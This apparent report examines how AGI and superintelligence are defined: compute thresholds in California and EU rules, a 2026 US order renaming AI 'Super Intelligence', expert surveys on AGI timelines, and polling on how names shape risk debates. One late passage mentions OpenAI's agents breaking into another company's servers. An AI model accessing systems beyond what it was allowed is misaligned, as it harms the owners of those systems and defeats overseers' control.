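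backslashN, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, drew a more alarming conclusion about international agreements. One proposal, called Plan A, had assumed that publishing better algorithms would be safe because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need less computation than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be large enough. I think this is a real problem for such plans, but the $10^{26}$ figure alone doesn't show that they have already failed. Half that amount would still occupy 100,000 of the chips described above for two weeks.

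Both thresholds count only training compute, so they also leave out the computation a model uses to answer people's questions. A company can improve those answers by letting the model reason for longer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring something closer to ability. Companies would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. They would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage when developers teach models to write code and solve scientific problems.

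Members of Congress are considering another solution, letting a regulator decide. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal bills, all concerned with frontier or advanced AI. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve, or the inputs used to develop them. Officials could then respond to a disclosure like Anthropic's without waiting for a new statute. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force, and frontier models will have advanced further by then.

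### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the US would now call AI "super intelligence". *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (The Express Tribune, 2026) quotes his promise to change American documents, "and hopefully the world's". *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

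In the same speech Trump refused to stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", and he rejected international supervision. Karnofsky had made much the same comparison ten years earlier to argue that AI's risks deserved more attention.

Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). He signed the executive order on 29 September. Six technology executives also signed it, including Amodei, who had complained that the term "AGI" carried too much hype.

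Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The law firm Wiley's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless amended separately.

In the order, which Giella quotes, Trump justifies the new name by saying that the most advanced systems now go well beyond copying or automating parts of human thinking, and that they help people do things in science and medicine that used to be impossible. That reasonably describes the best models of 2026, but the new name applies to everything that already counted as AI under the US Code.

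That definition of "Super Intelligence" covers spam filters. It also covers programs that recommend films, because they make recommendations for an objective their owner has set, such as keeping subscribers watching.

The definition might even exclude the kind of system that worries Carlsmith most, because it refers to "human-defined objectives". A lawyer could argue that a machine pursuing its own objectives is not Super Intelligence. I doubt a court would accept this, since people would have given the machine some objective to begin with.

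The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new statutory definition. No draft appears to have become public by 6 December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. Wiley expects the definition to reflect a speech in which he stressed economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness. Those are reasons to promote a technology, but they don't help anyone decide which systems the name should cover.

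### Resistance and mixed use

The day after Trump's order, Newsom signed a counter-order under which California's agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls this "declaring the obvious" and includes Newsom's joke that super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House.

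Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected on more substantive grounds. He promised on 1 December that from next year, when his party takes control of Congress, members would not use "SI" for AI in general, but only for frontier language models that have reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or come close to it, as Giella quotes him. This would preserve the distinction between AI and superintelligence that Trump's order removes, although people could easily disagree about which models are "close to" the bar.

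*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new name more aspirational than accurate. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". But on 4 December he also said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it.

Federal agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. Giella found that the State Department introduces one programme as its main effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed under its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. Some of this inconsistency may be because the name changed while projects were already under way.

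A more lasting problem, according to Wiley, is that companies may have to follow federal documents about "SI" alongside state laws, international standards and internal policies about "AI". Federal officials also still need a separate name for the most capable models, because "Super Intelligence" now includes systems such as spam filters. For example, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" gave "frontier developers" until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

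### A ban on superintelligence beside a federal document

A bill consisting only of the sentence "No one may develop or deploy superintelligence" would seem to ban work that the Energy Department is paying for. In its announcement, the department promises to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science".

If a court gave the bill's key word the meaning in Trump's order, the bill would ban developing or deploying any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, including computer systems that forecast the weather.

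The Sanders and Casar bill avoids this result because it defines "Artificial Superintelligence", and courts normally apply a statute's own definition. Trump's order also doesn't change what a statute means. The risk is greater for a bill that leaves the word undefined or borrows a federal definition, especially if Congress later adopts a definition based on the order.

Even the Sanders and Casar bill would become hard to read if Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout federal law. Its definition of artificial superintelligence begins with "an artificial intelligence system" whose abilities match or exceed those of people, and this would become "a Super Intelligence system". The bill's scope would not change, and nearly all Super Intelligence would remain legal. But voters would hear a debate about banning superintelligence while federal agencies advertised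 their use of Super Intelligence, and the two terms sound the same when spoken. Opponents of a ban could exploit the confusion by telling people that the ban would outlaw ordinary software.

### The verdict on the five cases

| Case | California's frontier model | EU general-purpose AI with systemic risk | "Super Intelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance system | No, it is too narrow | No, for the same reason | Yes |
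| Remote worker | Only above $10^{26}$ operations | Presumed above $10^{25}$, possible below | Yes |
| Costly scientist | Only above $10^{26}$ operations | Probably, if training passed $10^{25}$ | Yes |
| Researcher without goals | Only above $10^{26}$ operations | Probably, if training passed $10^{25}$ | Yes |
| Best public models of late 2026 | Some, but not most of the year's Claude models | Very likely | Yes |

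The surveillance system falls outside both sets of rules for general models, however much computation it took to train. EU legislators wrote separate rules for AI in policing, which would cover some similar systems. But they exempted AI used only for national security, and a government that relied on the surveillance system to stay in power would presumably claim that exemption.

The costly scientist uses a billion dollars' worth of computation for each answer, but both thresholds count only the computation used to train it. If its developer had found a way to train it with little computation, it could match the best scientists alive and still face fewer rules than a mediocre chatbot that took far more computation to train.

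## How the definition changes the forecast date

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends partly on what the forecaster expects to happen and partly on what they mean by AGI. When forecasts disagree, it is usually hard to tell which of these is the reason, because people who define AGI differently often have different expectations too. The research group AI Impacts has come closest to separating the two, by giving differently worded questions to randomly chosen groups of AI researchers.

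### Two questions that should have had the same answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." It asked 774 about the "full automation of labor", which exists when people can build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were asked to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

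AI Impacts had surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 and 738 in 2022, using almost the same wording. The table shows the year by which the combined answers give a 50 percent chance of each milestone. The first figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives it as 122 years after the survey.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
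| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. The gap is unlikely to be due to luck in who received which question, since AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on the survey that it chose the groups at random.

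The method of combining the answers doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap also appears in the raw responses. Adamczewski (2024) examined these in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50 percent gave a median answer of 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30 percent for tasks and 2 percent for occupations.

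Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference seems too small to explain the gap, unless many researchers expected a very long disruption. Before answering, the people asked about occupations had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. The jobs they most often named as among the last were in computing and mathematics, which is close to their own work.

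Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. Even Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasting describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey question explicitly excluded.

The wording of the question also changed the forecast, even when the definition stayed the same. Researchers asked to give a year for each probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, which correspond to roughly 2040 and 2057.

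Writers who report a date from the survey mostly use the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He recommends combining the two questions, which gives a median of 2073. That would stop writers from choosing whichever date they prefer, but it combines answers to questions that respondents evidently understood differently, so it is unclear what is supposed to happen in 2073.

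### Other surveys, older and newer

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13 used a lower standard for high-level machine intelligence, which only had to do most jobs as well as a typical person. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that the median answers from the survey's 170 respondents were a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts, and the AGI researchers, who might be expected to give early dates, were the most eager to take part.

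The date experts forecast for "high-level machine intelligence" went from 2040 to 2061 between two surveys about three years apart. This doesn't show that experts became much more pessimistic, because the later survey used a stricter definition, which required machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task. Different people also answered it, so nobody can say how much of the 21-year difference came from the wording.

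*Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey at three AI conferences in 2018. The same people were asked when AI would be able to do 90 percent and 99 percent of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast gave a 50 percent chance of reaching 90 percent within 25 years and 99 percent within 50 years, so the stricter threshold doubled the forecast time.

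All these answers predate the AI models of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. It covered AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. AGI meant a commercial system that met two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
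- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert date was 2050, and the median superforecaster date was 2047. These dates are easy to misread, because respondents first gave the probability that most of the survey panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The median was 80 percent. They then gave a date on the assumption that this would happen. For a typical expert, the overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about

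$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

Experts put the conditional chance at 75 percent by 2065. Drawing a straight line between the two dates suggests that the overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057. This estimate is rough because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

The experts were also predicting when people would agree that AGI had arrived. That could be years after the system itself exists, since people already argue about whether it does. This may be why their date is slightly later than the 2023 survey's 2047, even though their AGI needs no robots, can fail at some tasks and can cost more than a person. Or the panel may be more sceptical than the researchers surveyed in 2023. The dates are even harder to compare because a footnote to the results describes AGI as beating top human performance, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

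### Metaculus turns AGI into a list of tests

The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI, each with its own list of tests. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* compares them.

| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound |
| Score 90 percent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90 percent on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75 percent in each subject |
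| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using a robot |

One system has to pass all the tests in a column. The model car test in the "general" question requires robotics, so a system could do every office job and still not qualify. A company could also train a model specifically for the four "weakly general" tests, and passing them would show little about whether the model could do a job.

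Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They think such questions tend to produce earlier dates than surveys because a question has to be narrower than most ideas of AGI for anyone to settle it, and narrower targets are easier to reach. The criteria also leave room for judgment, since the "general" question can be settled by a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a vote by the question's author and two experts.

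### Cotra's date and the bar that moved

Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. In a later report for Open Philanthropy, published in 2020, Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take to train such AI, and put the median arrival date at about 2050.

In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. She had changed some of her views, for example because larger models had continued to succeed. But she also said she was now picturing a more specific and somewhat lower bar, centred on AI that could automate AI research. So part of the ten-year change came from redefining what she was forecasting, even though the name stayed the same.

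Sarma and colleagues report that newer data on computing and algorithms moves the central estimates of such models to around 2030. They also warn that modest changes to the assumptions about the brain can shift the result by decades, so the date would be uncertain even with a precise definition.

### How a strict reading produced less than 1 percent

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays on AI topics, including the probability of AGI by 2043. It defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less." The judges' estimates of that probability ranged from about 10 to 45 percent.

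In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability at 0.4 percent. They took the definition to require that such systems exist and be in use on a large scale by 2043, and they called this "transformative AGI". They calculated the figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed.

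| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run, for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI doesn't itself cause a delay | 90% |
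| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Much of the low result comes from their reading of the definition. Suppose AGI only has to exist somewhere, at any price and without a robot body. The first two steps are then the main ones, and they give

$$0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.24$$

This 24 percent is 60 times the published answer and well within the judges' range. If all five kinds of derailment could also prevent the invention, the figure would be about 9 percent. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about the chance of "AGI by 2043", with one reporting 0.4 percent and the other 24 percent.

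The requirement for robots follows from the contest's wording, since many valuable tasks are physical. The requirement for large-scale use is harder to justify, because the contest asked what AI could learn to do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend it by pointing out that the judges cared about existential risk, and that some of the feared disasters involve machines taking over large amounts of ordinary work. But they accept that a single devastating attack wouldn't require AI to be cheap or widely used.

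They also admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They checked for alternative routes and tried to estimate each probability conditional on the steps before it. But the strict definition still made the problem worse, because each extra requirement multiplied the odds by another number below one.

### One set of beliefs, five dates

Sorting the forecasts into the three stages used by Sarma and colleagues (capability, use and effects on society) removes some of the apparent disagreement.

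| What the forecast was about | Forecast | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Most jobs, as well as a typical person (2012–13) | 2040 | Capability |
| A model that could transform the economy, affordable to train (2020) | About 2050 | Capability, standing in for effects on society |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (2023) | 2047 | Capability |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply (2023) | 2116 | Capability, though some may have answered about use |
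| Nearly all valuable work, at human cost and on a large scale (2023) | 0.4 percent by 2043 | Use |
| Metaculus's tests (early 2026) | About 2033 | Capability |
| Agreement that a commercial AGI exists (2026) | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Capability, plus recognition |

Amodei's early dates for powerful AI also concern capability, as do most of the forecasts in the table. The three stages therefore can't explain why those forecasts range from 2033 to 2116. The forecasts also differ in their standard of comparison, the range of tasks they cover and who answered.

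An invented forecaster shows how much the choice of milestone can matter on its own. Suppose that in late 2026 she gives these median dates:

| Milestone | Her date |
|---|---|
| A company has a system that matches the median skilled adult on most mental tasks | 2027 |
| Anyone can buy a system that beats 90 percent of professionals at nearly all office tasks | 2030 |
| Machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2035 |
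| Machines actually do most of the work that people were paid for in 2026 | 2040 |
| The world economy doubles in two and a half years | 2045 |

A forecaster could honestly say that AGI will arrive in 2027 or in 2045, depending on the definition. The 2027 date uses roughly Google DeepMind's "Competent" level, and the 2045 date uses Cotra's growth threshold for transformative AI. If a newspaper printed 2045 this year and 2027 next year, it could report that her timeline had shortened by 18 years, though she hadn't changed her mind.

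Suppose a colleague expects each milestone five years later than she does. He uses "AGI" for the first milestone and says 2032, while she uses it for the last and says 2045. He sounds 13 years more optimistic, although he is more pessimistic about every milestone. The average of their two answers would not match either person's forecast for any milestone.

### Did views change, or did the targets move?

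Forecast dates have moved both because definitions changed and because views changed, but the best evidence that views changed comes from asking the same question at different times. AI Impacts kept its definitions fixed in its surveys of researchers. Its forecast date for machines doing every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier by 2023. By then it had widened its pool of researchers from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

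Even with fixed wording, the size and direction of the change depend on the question. The date for automating every occupation moved about 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in one year. The survey also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, in both 2022 and 2023. Their dates moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Researchers evidently changed their minds much more about AI in general than about most of the specific tasks.

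Because Metaculus uses lists of tests, the move in its forecast from about 2070 to 2033 is also good evidence of a real shift, although the people forecasting in 2026 weren't necessarily the same as in 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute has a smaller but cleaner comparison, because it asked the same people the same question twice. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. There was a real but modest shift towards greater expected impact, with the experts' average rising from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

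Comparisons between different surveys are much weaker. Comparing the headline dates of 2040, 2061, 2060, 2047 and 2050 would suggest that experts were most optimistic in 2012–13, before most of the progress had happened. Even surveys that share a name may not be comparable. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that another group's 2019 follow-up to the 2016 survey reworded many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence.

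### Scoring forecasts that people can check

Nobody can yet say which of these AGI dates was most accurate, but some forecasters also made predictions that can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such predictions, including his own, with the results.

| Target | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
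| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
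| Solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd found that what the leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. He had made five formal forecasts himself. Three results fell within his ranges, and two came much sooner than he expected.

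Other forecasters made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

These results are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's measurable abilities would improve, but weaker evidence about who is right on AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted AI's progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. People can therefore agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how test scores lead to wider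 abilities and effects.

Todd's forecasts about society were more accurate than his forecasts about benchmarks. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. The test scores would therefore give the invented forecaster good reason to bring forward her dates for what AI can do, but much less reason to change the year in which she expects the world economy to take off.

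## How the name changes arguments about risk

A forecaster who changes her definition of AGI can move her date by decades. Many people who write about AI think the name also matters in a less obvious way, because it shapes how readers react before anyone has described the system. That idea combines three claims, which would need separate tests:

- Attention: a name makes people think of one kind of danger and overlook others. If so, people who read the same description under different names should list different dangers first.
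- Seriousness: a name affects who takes the worry seriously. Economists, for example, should find the same argument more credible under one name than under another.
- Policy: a name favours some policies. Support for a ban should rise or fall when only the name changes.

No published experiment seems to have done this with "AGI", "superintelligence", "transformative AI" and "powerful AI". The closest evidence comes from experiments on more ordinary words.

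### Experiments on wording

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues gave each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms for a system that makes or supports decisions. The terms included "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". People saw no description of the system, so they rated whatever the term brought to mind.

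| Rating | Share of the variation explained by the term |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% |
| Tangibility | 36% |
| Competence | 18% |
| Controllability | 14% |
| Human-likeness | 14% |
| Complexity | 11% |

Controllability matters most for arguments about risk. People thought computers, computer programs and even robots were easier to control than "artificial intelligence", which they also found more humanlike than most of the others. This is fairly good evidence that a name can bring a particular danger to mind. But the participants knew only the system's name, which probably made its effect larger. The name made no significant difference when they judged whether a system would do better than a person at 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness.

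In a second experiment, 622 people read about a system or a human manager that either assigned work in a factory or evaluated an employee at a call centre. Overall, people rated an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer and more trustworthy than "artificial intelligence". But the statistical model got the best ratings of any system for evaluating the employee and the worst for assigning the work, so a name that reassures people in one setting may not in another.

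*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested longer texts. Participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written with either humanlike wording, such as "how they think", or neutral wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues compared participants' views before and after reading on 13 measures, including the risk of losing control of AI. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

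Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. A text's claims therefore seem to matter more than how humanlike its wording is, at least after one sitting. Repeated exposure over years could have effects that this experiment did not test for.

People who make the attention claim often complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, didn't consistently fall. One experiment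 gave weak evidence that people rated the impact of those harms lower, but the effect didn't appear in the next, larger experiment.

This is strong evidence against a simple version of the complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't rule out distraction in institutions. A grantmaker with a fixed budget has to take money from one problem to spend it on another, even if the public can worry about both.

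There is less evidence about whether the name affects who takes the worry seriously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. One was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. But the texts also differed in author, argument and style, so a difference in the experts' reactions wouldn't show that the terms caused it.

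A direct test would be affordable. Suppose 58 percent of people oppose building a system called "superintelligence", and 53 percent oppose the same system when it is called "AGI". For an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.58 \times 0.42 + 0.53 \times 0.47)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}545$$

people for each name. Four names would take about 6,200 people, far fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. A test on economists or defence officials would be harder, because there are fewer of them and they are less likely to answer surveys.

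### What the polls asked

Pollsters have used several names for advanced AI, but they have usually changed the rest of the question along with the name. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to comparing AGI with superintelligence. It reports a survey in which 2,000 American adults read descriptions of "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled experts, and "Superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

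In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17 percent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 30 percent thought the same of superhuman AI. Somewhat fewer wanted developers to wait until the AI was safe and controllable when it was superhuman (about 34 percent) than when it was expert-level (40 percent).

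This can't be attributed to the names, because the systems were different. The descriptions also differed in tone. The description of expert-level AI mentioned "significant risks", while that of superhuman AI mentioned "extreme risks" and added that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The institute published the results three days before it launched its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

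The 2026 polls are even harder to compare. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a newer survey by Bryson Gillette, and the news site Common Dreams reports one by the polling firm Data for Progress. The AI Policy Institute describes its own survey in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

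| What the question was about | What it asked | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI, smarter than humans at nearly everything | Should companies build it? | 58% opposed | Mousicos |
| AI smarter than humans | Should companies wait until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agreed | AI Policy Institute |
| AI more powerful than today's | A temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% chose the ban | AI Policy Institute |
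| AI more powerful than today's | A temporary ban, or no regulation? | 63% chose the ban | AI Policy Institute |
| Advanced AI and superintelligence together | Pause the first and ban the second? | 68% in favour | Common Dreams |
| AI | How fast is it developing? | 64% said too fast | Ortutay and Sanders |

Support for the temporary ban rose by 42 points when the alternative changed from safety standards to no regulation, even though the AI was the same. Researchers would have to rule out effects like this before concluding that a name changed public opinion. The Data for Progress question is also flawed because it combined two policies, so respondents could not show that they liked only one of them.

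CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, in the same month that 68 percent backed the pause and ban. The difference could mean that "superintelligence" sounds more alarming than "AI". It could equally mean that people like the chatbots they have and would rather ban systems that don't exist yet.

Some survey questions also mix the names. A 2023 survey described in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked about banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a paper from the same survey project, acknowledges that the researchers didn't systematically vary how they framed their questions, to limit the survey's length.

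### Did "superintelligence" invite ridicule?

Some writers blame the word "superintelligence" for making a single runaway machine the standard picture of AI risk, and for making that risk easy to mock. Some evidence supports the first claim. Critch and Krueger avoided the term partly because Bostrom's arguments seemed to assume a rational agent. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made AGI easy to talk about, but that this didn't mean AGI was the greatest risk.

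But this expert found the stories memorable. The picture is also older than Bostrom's use of "superintelligence": Good described a runaway process in 1965, using the term "ultraintelligent machine". Bostrom's account also includes collective superintelligence, so the word doesn't require a single agent.

*Big bang, low bar* documents the ridicule. It quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about existential risk from AI "sound closer to a religion than research", and a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". These critics were objecting to predictions of catastrophe, and they could have made the same objection whatever the AI was called.

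People's reception of the word "superintelligence" changed while the word stayed the same, which is the best evidence against blaming the word for how people respond to arguments about risk. According to Walker, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence in September 2026. A month later, Ortutay and Sanders wrote that loss of control, "once the stuff of science fiction", had become a more pressing concern. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. These events explain the change better than terminology does.

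### "Transformative AI" and "powerful AI" for different audiences

The term "transformative AI" may have made economists and governance researchers more willing to join the discussion, because its definition compares AI's effects to familiar historical changes and doesn't involve consciousness. The main evidence is that researchers in both fields used the term. Trammell and Korinek put it in the title of their review of growth theory, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote a paper about its definition.

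Publications like these show that such researchers found the term acceptable, but not that it attracted them to the subject. Economists already studied automation and growth, and Trammell and Korinek could have asked what happens when machines do all work even if the new name hadn't existed. Open Philanthropy also paid for research on the subject. To separate the effect of the name from the effects of funding and progress in AI, someone would need to find economists who ignored the question until they saw it described as transformative AI.

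The case that "powerful AI" suited national-security audiences rests mostly on Anthropic's submission to the White House and on Amodei's essay about an imaginary national security adviser. Again, the content is a simpler explanation for officials' interest than the name. Officials who care about weapons, chips and China have reasons to read about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", whatever it is called. They also seem comfortable with "AGI", the name Amodei wanted to avoid. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that RAND, which has long advised the US military, has compared AGI to nuclear technology.

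A security framing can change who supports a policy. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported federal national-security testing of the most capable models, while 72 percent of each group supported mandatory safety testing before release. The questions described different policies, so the comparison is only weak evidence of the wording's effect.

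### "AGI" as a finish line

The most important historical claim is that the name "AGI" encourages a race by suggesting a finish line. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The word "acquiring" makes sense only if AGI is something a country either has or lacks, like a bomb, rather than software that gradually improves.

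A belief in a finish line can make risky choices look sensible. Suppose two countries each have a 50 percent chance of finishing first, and one of them could raise its chance to 60 percent by skipping safety work. Let $V_1$ be the value of coming first and $V_2$ the value of coming second. The expected gain from skipping the work is

$$0.10 \times (V_1 - V_2)$$

A country might raise its chance of coming first in AI by 10 percentage points by skipping safety work. If AI is like electricity, coming second might be worth 90 when coming first is worth 100, so skipping the work gains the country 1 on average. If the winner gets a permanent advantage and the loser gets nothing, the average gain is 10. A country that counted the added risk of an accident as a loss of 5 would do the safety work in the first case and skip it in the second.

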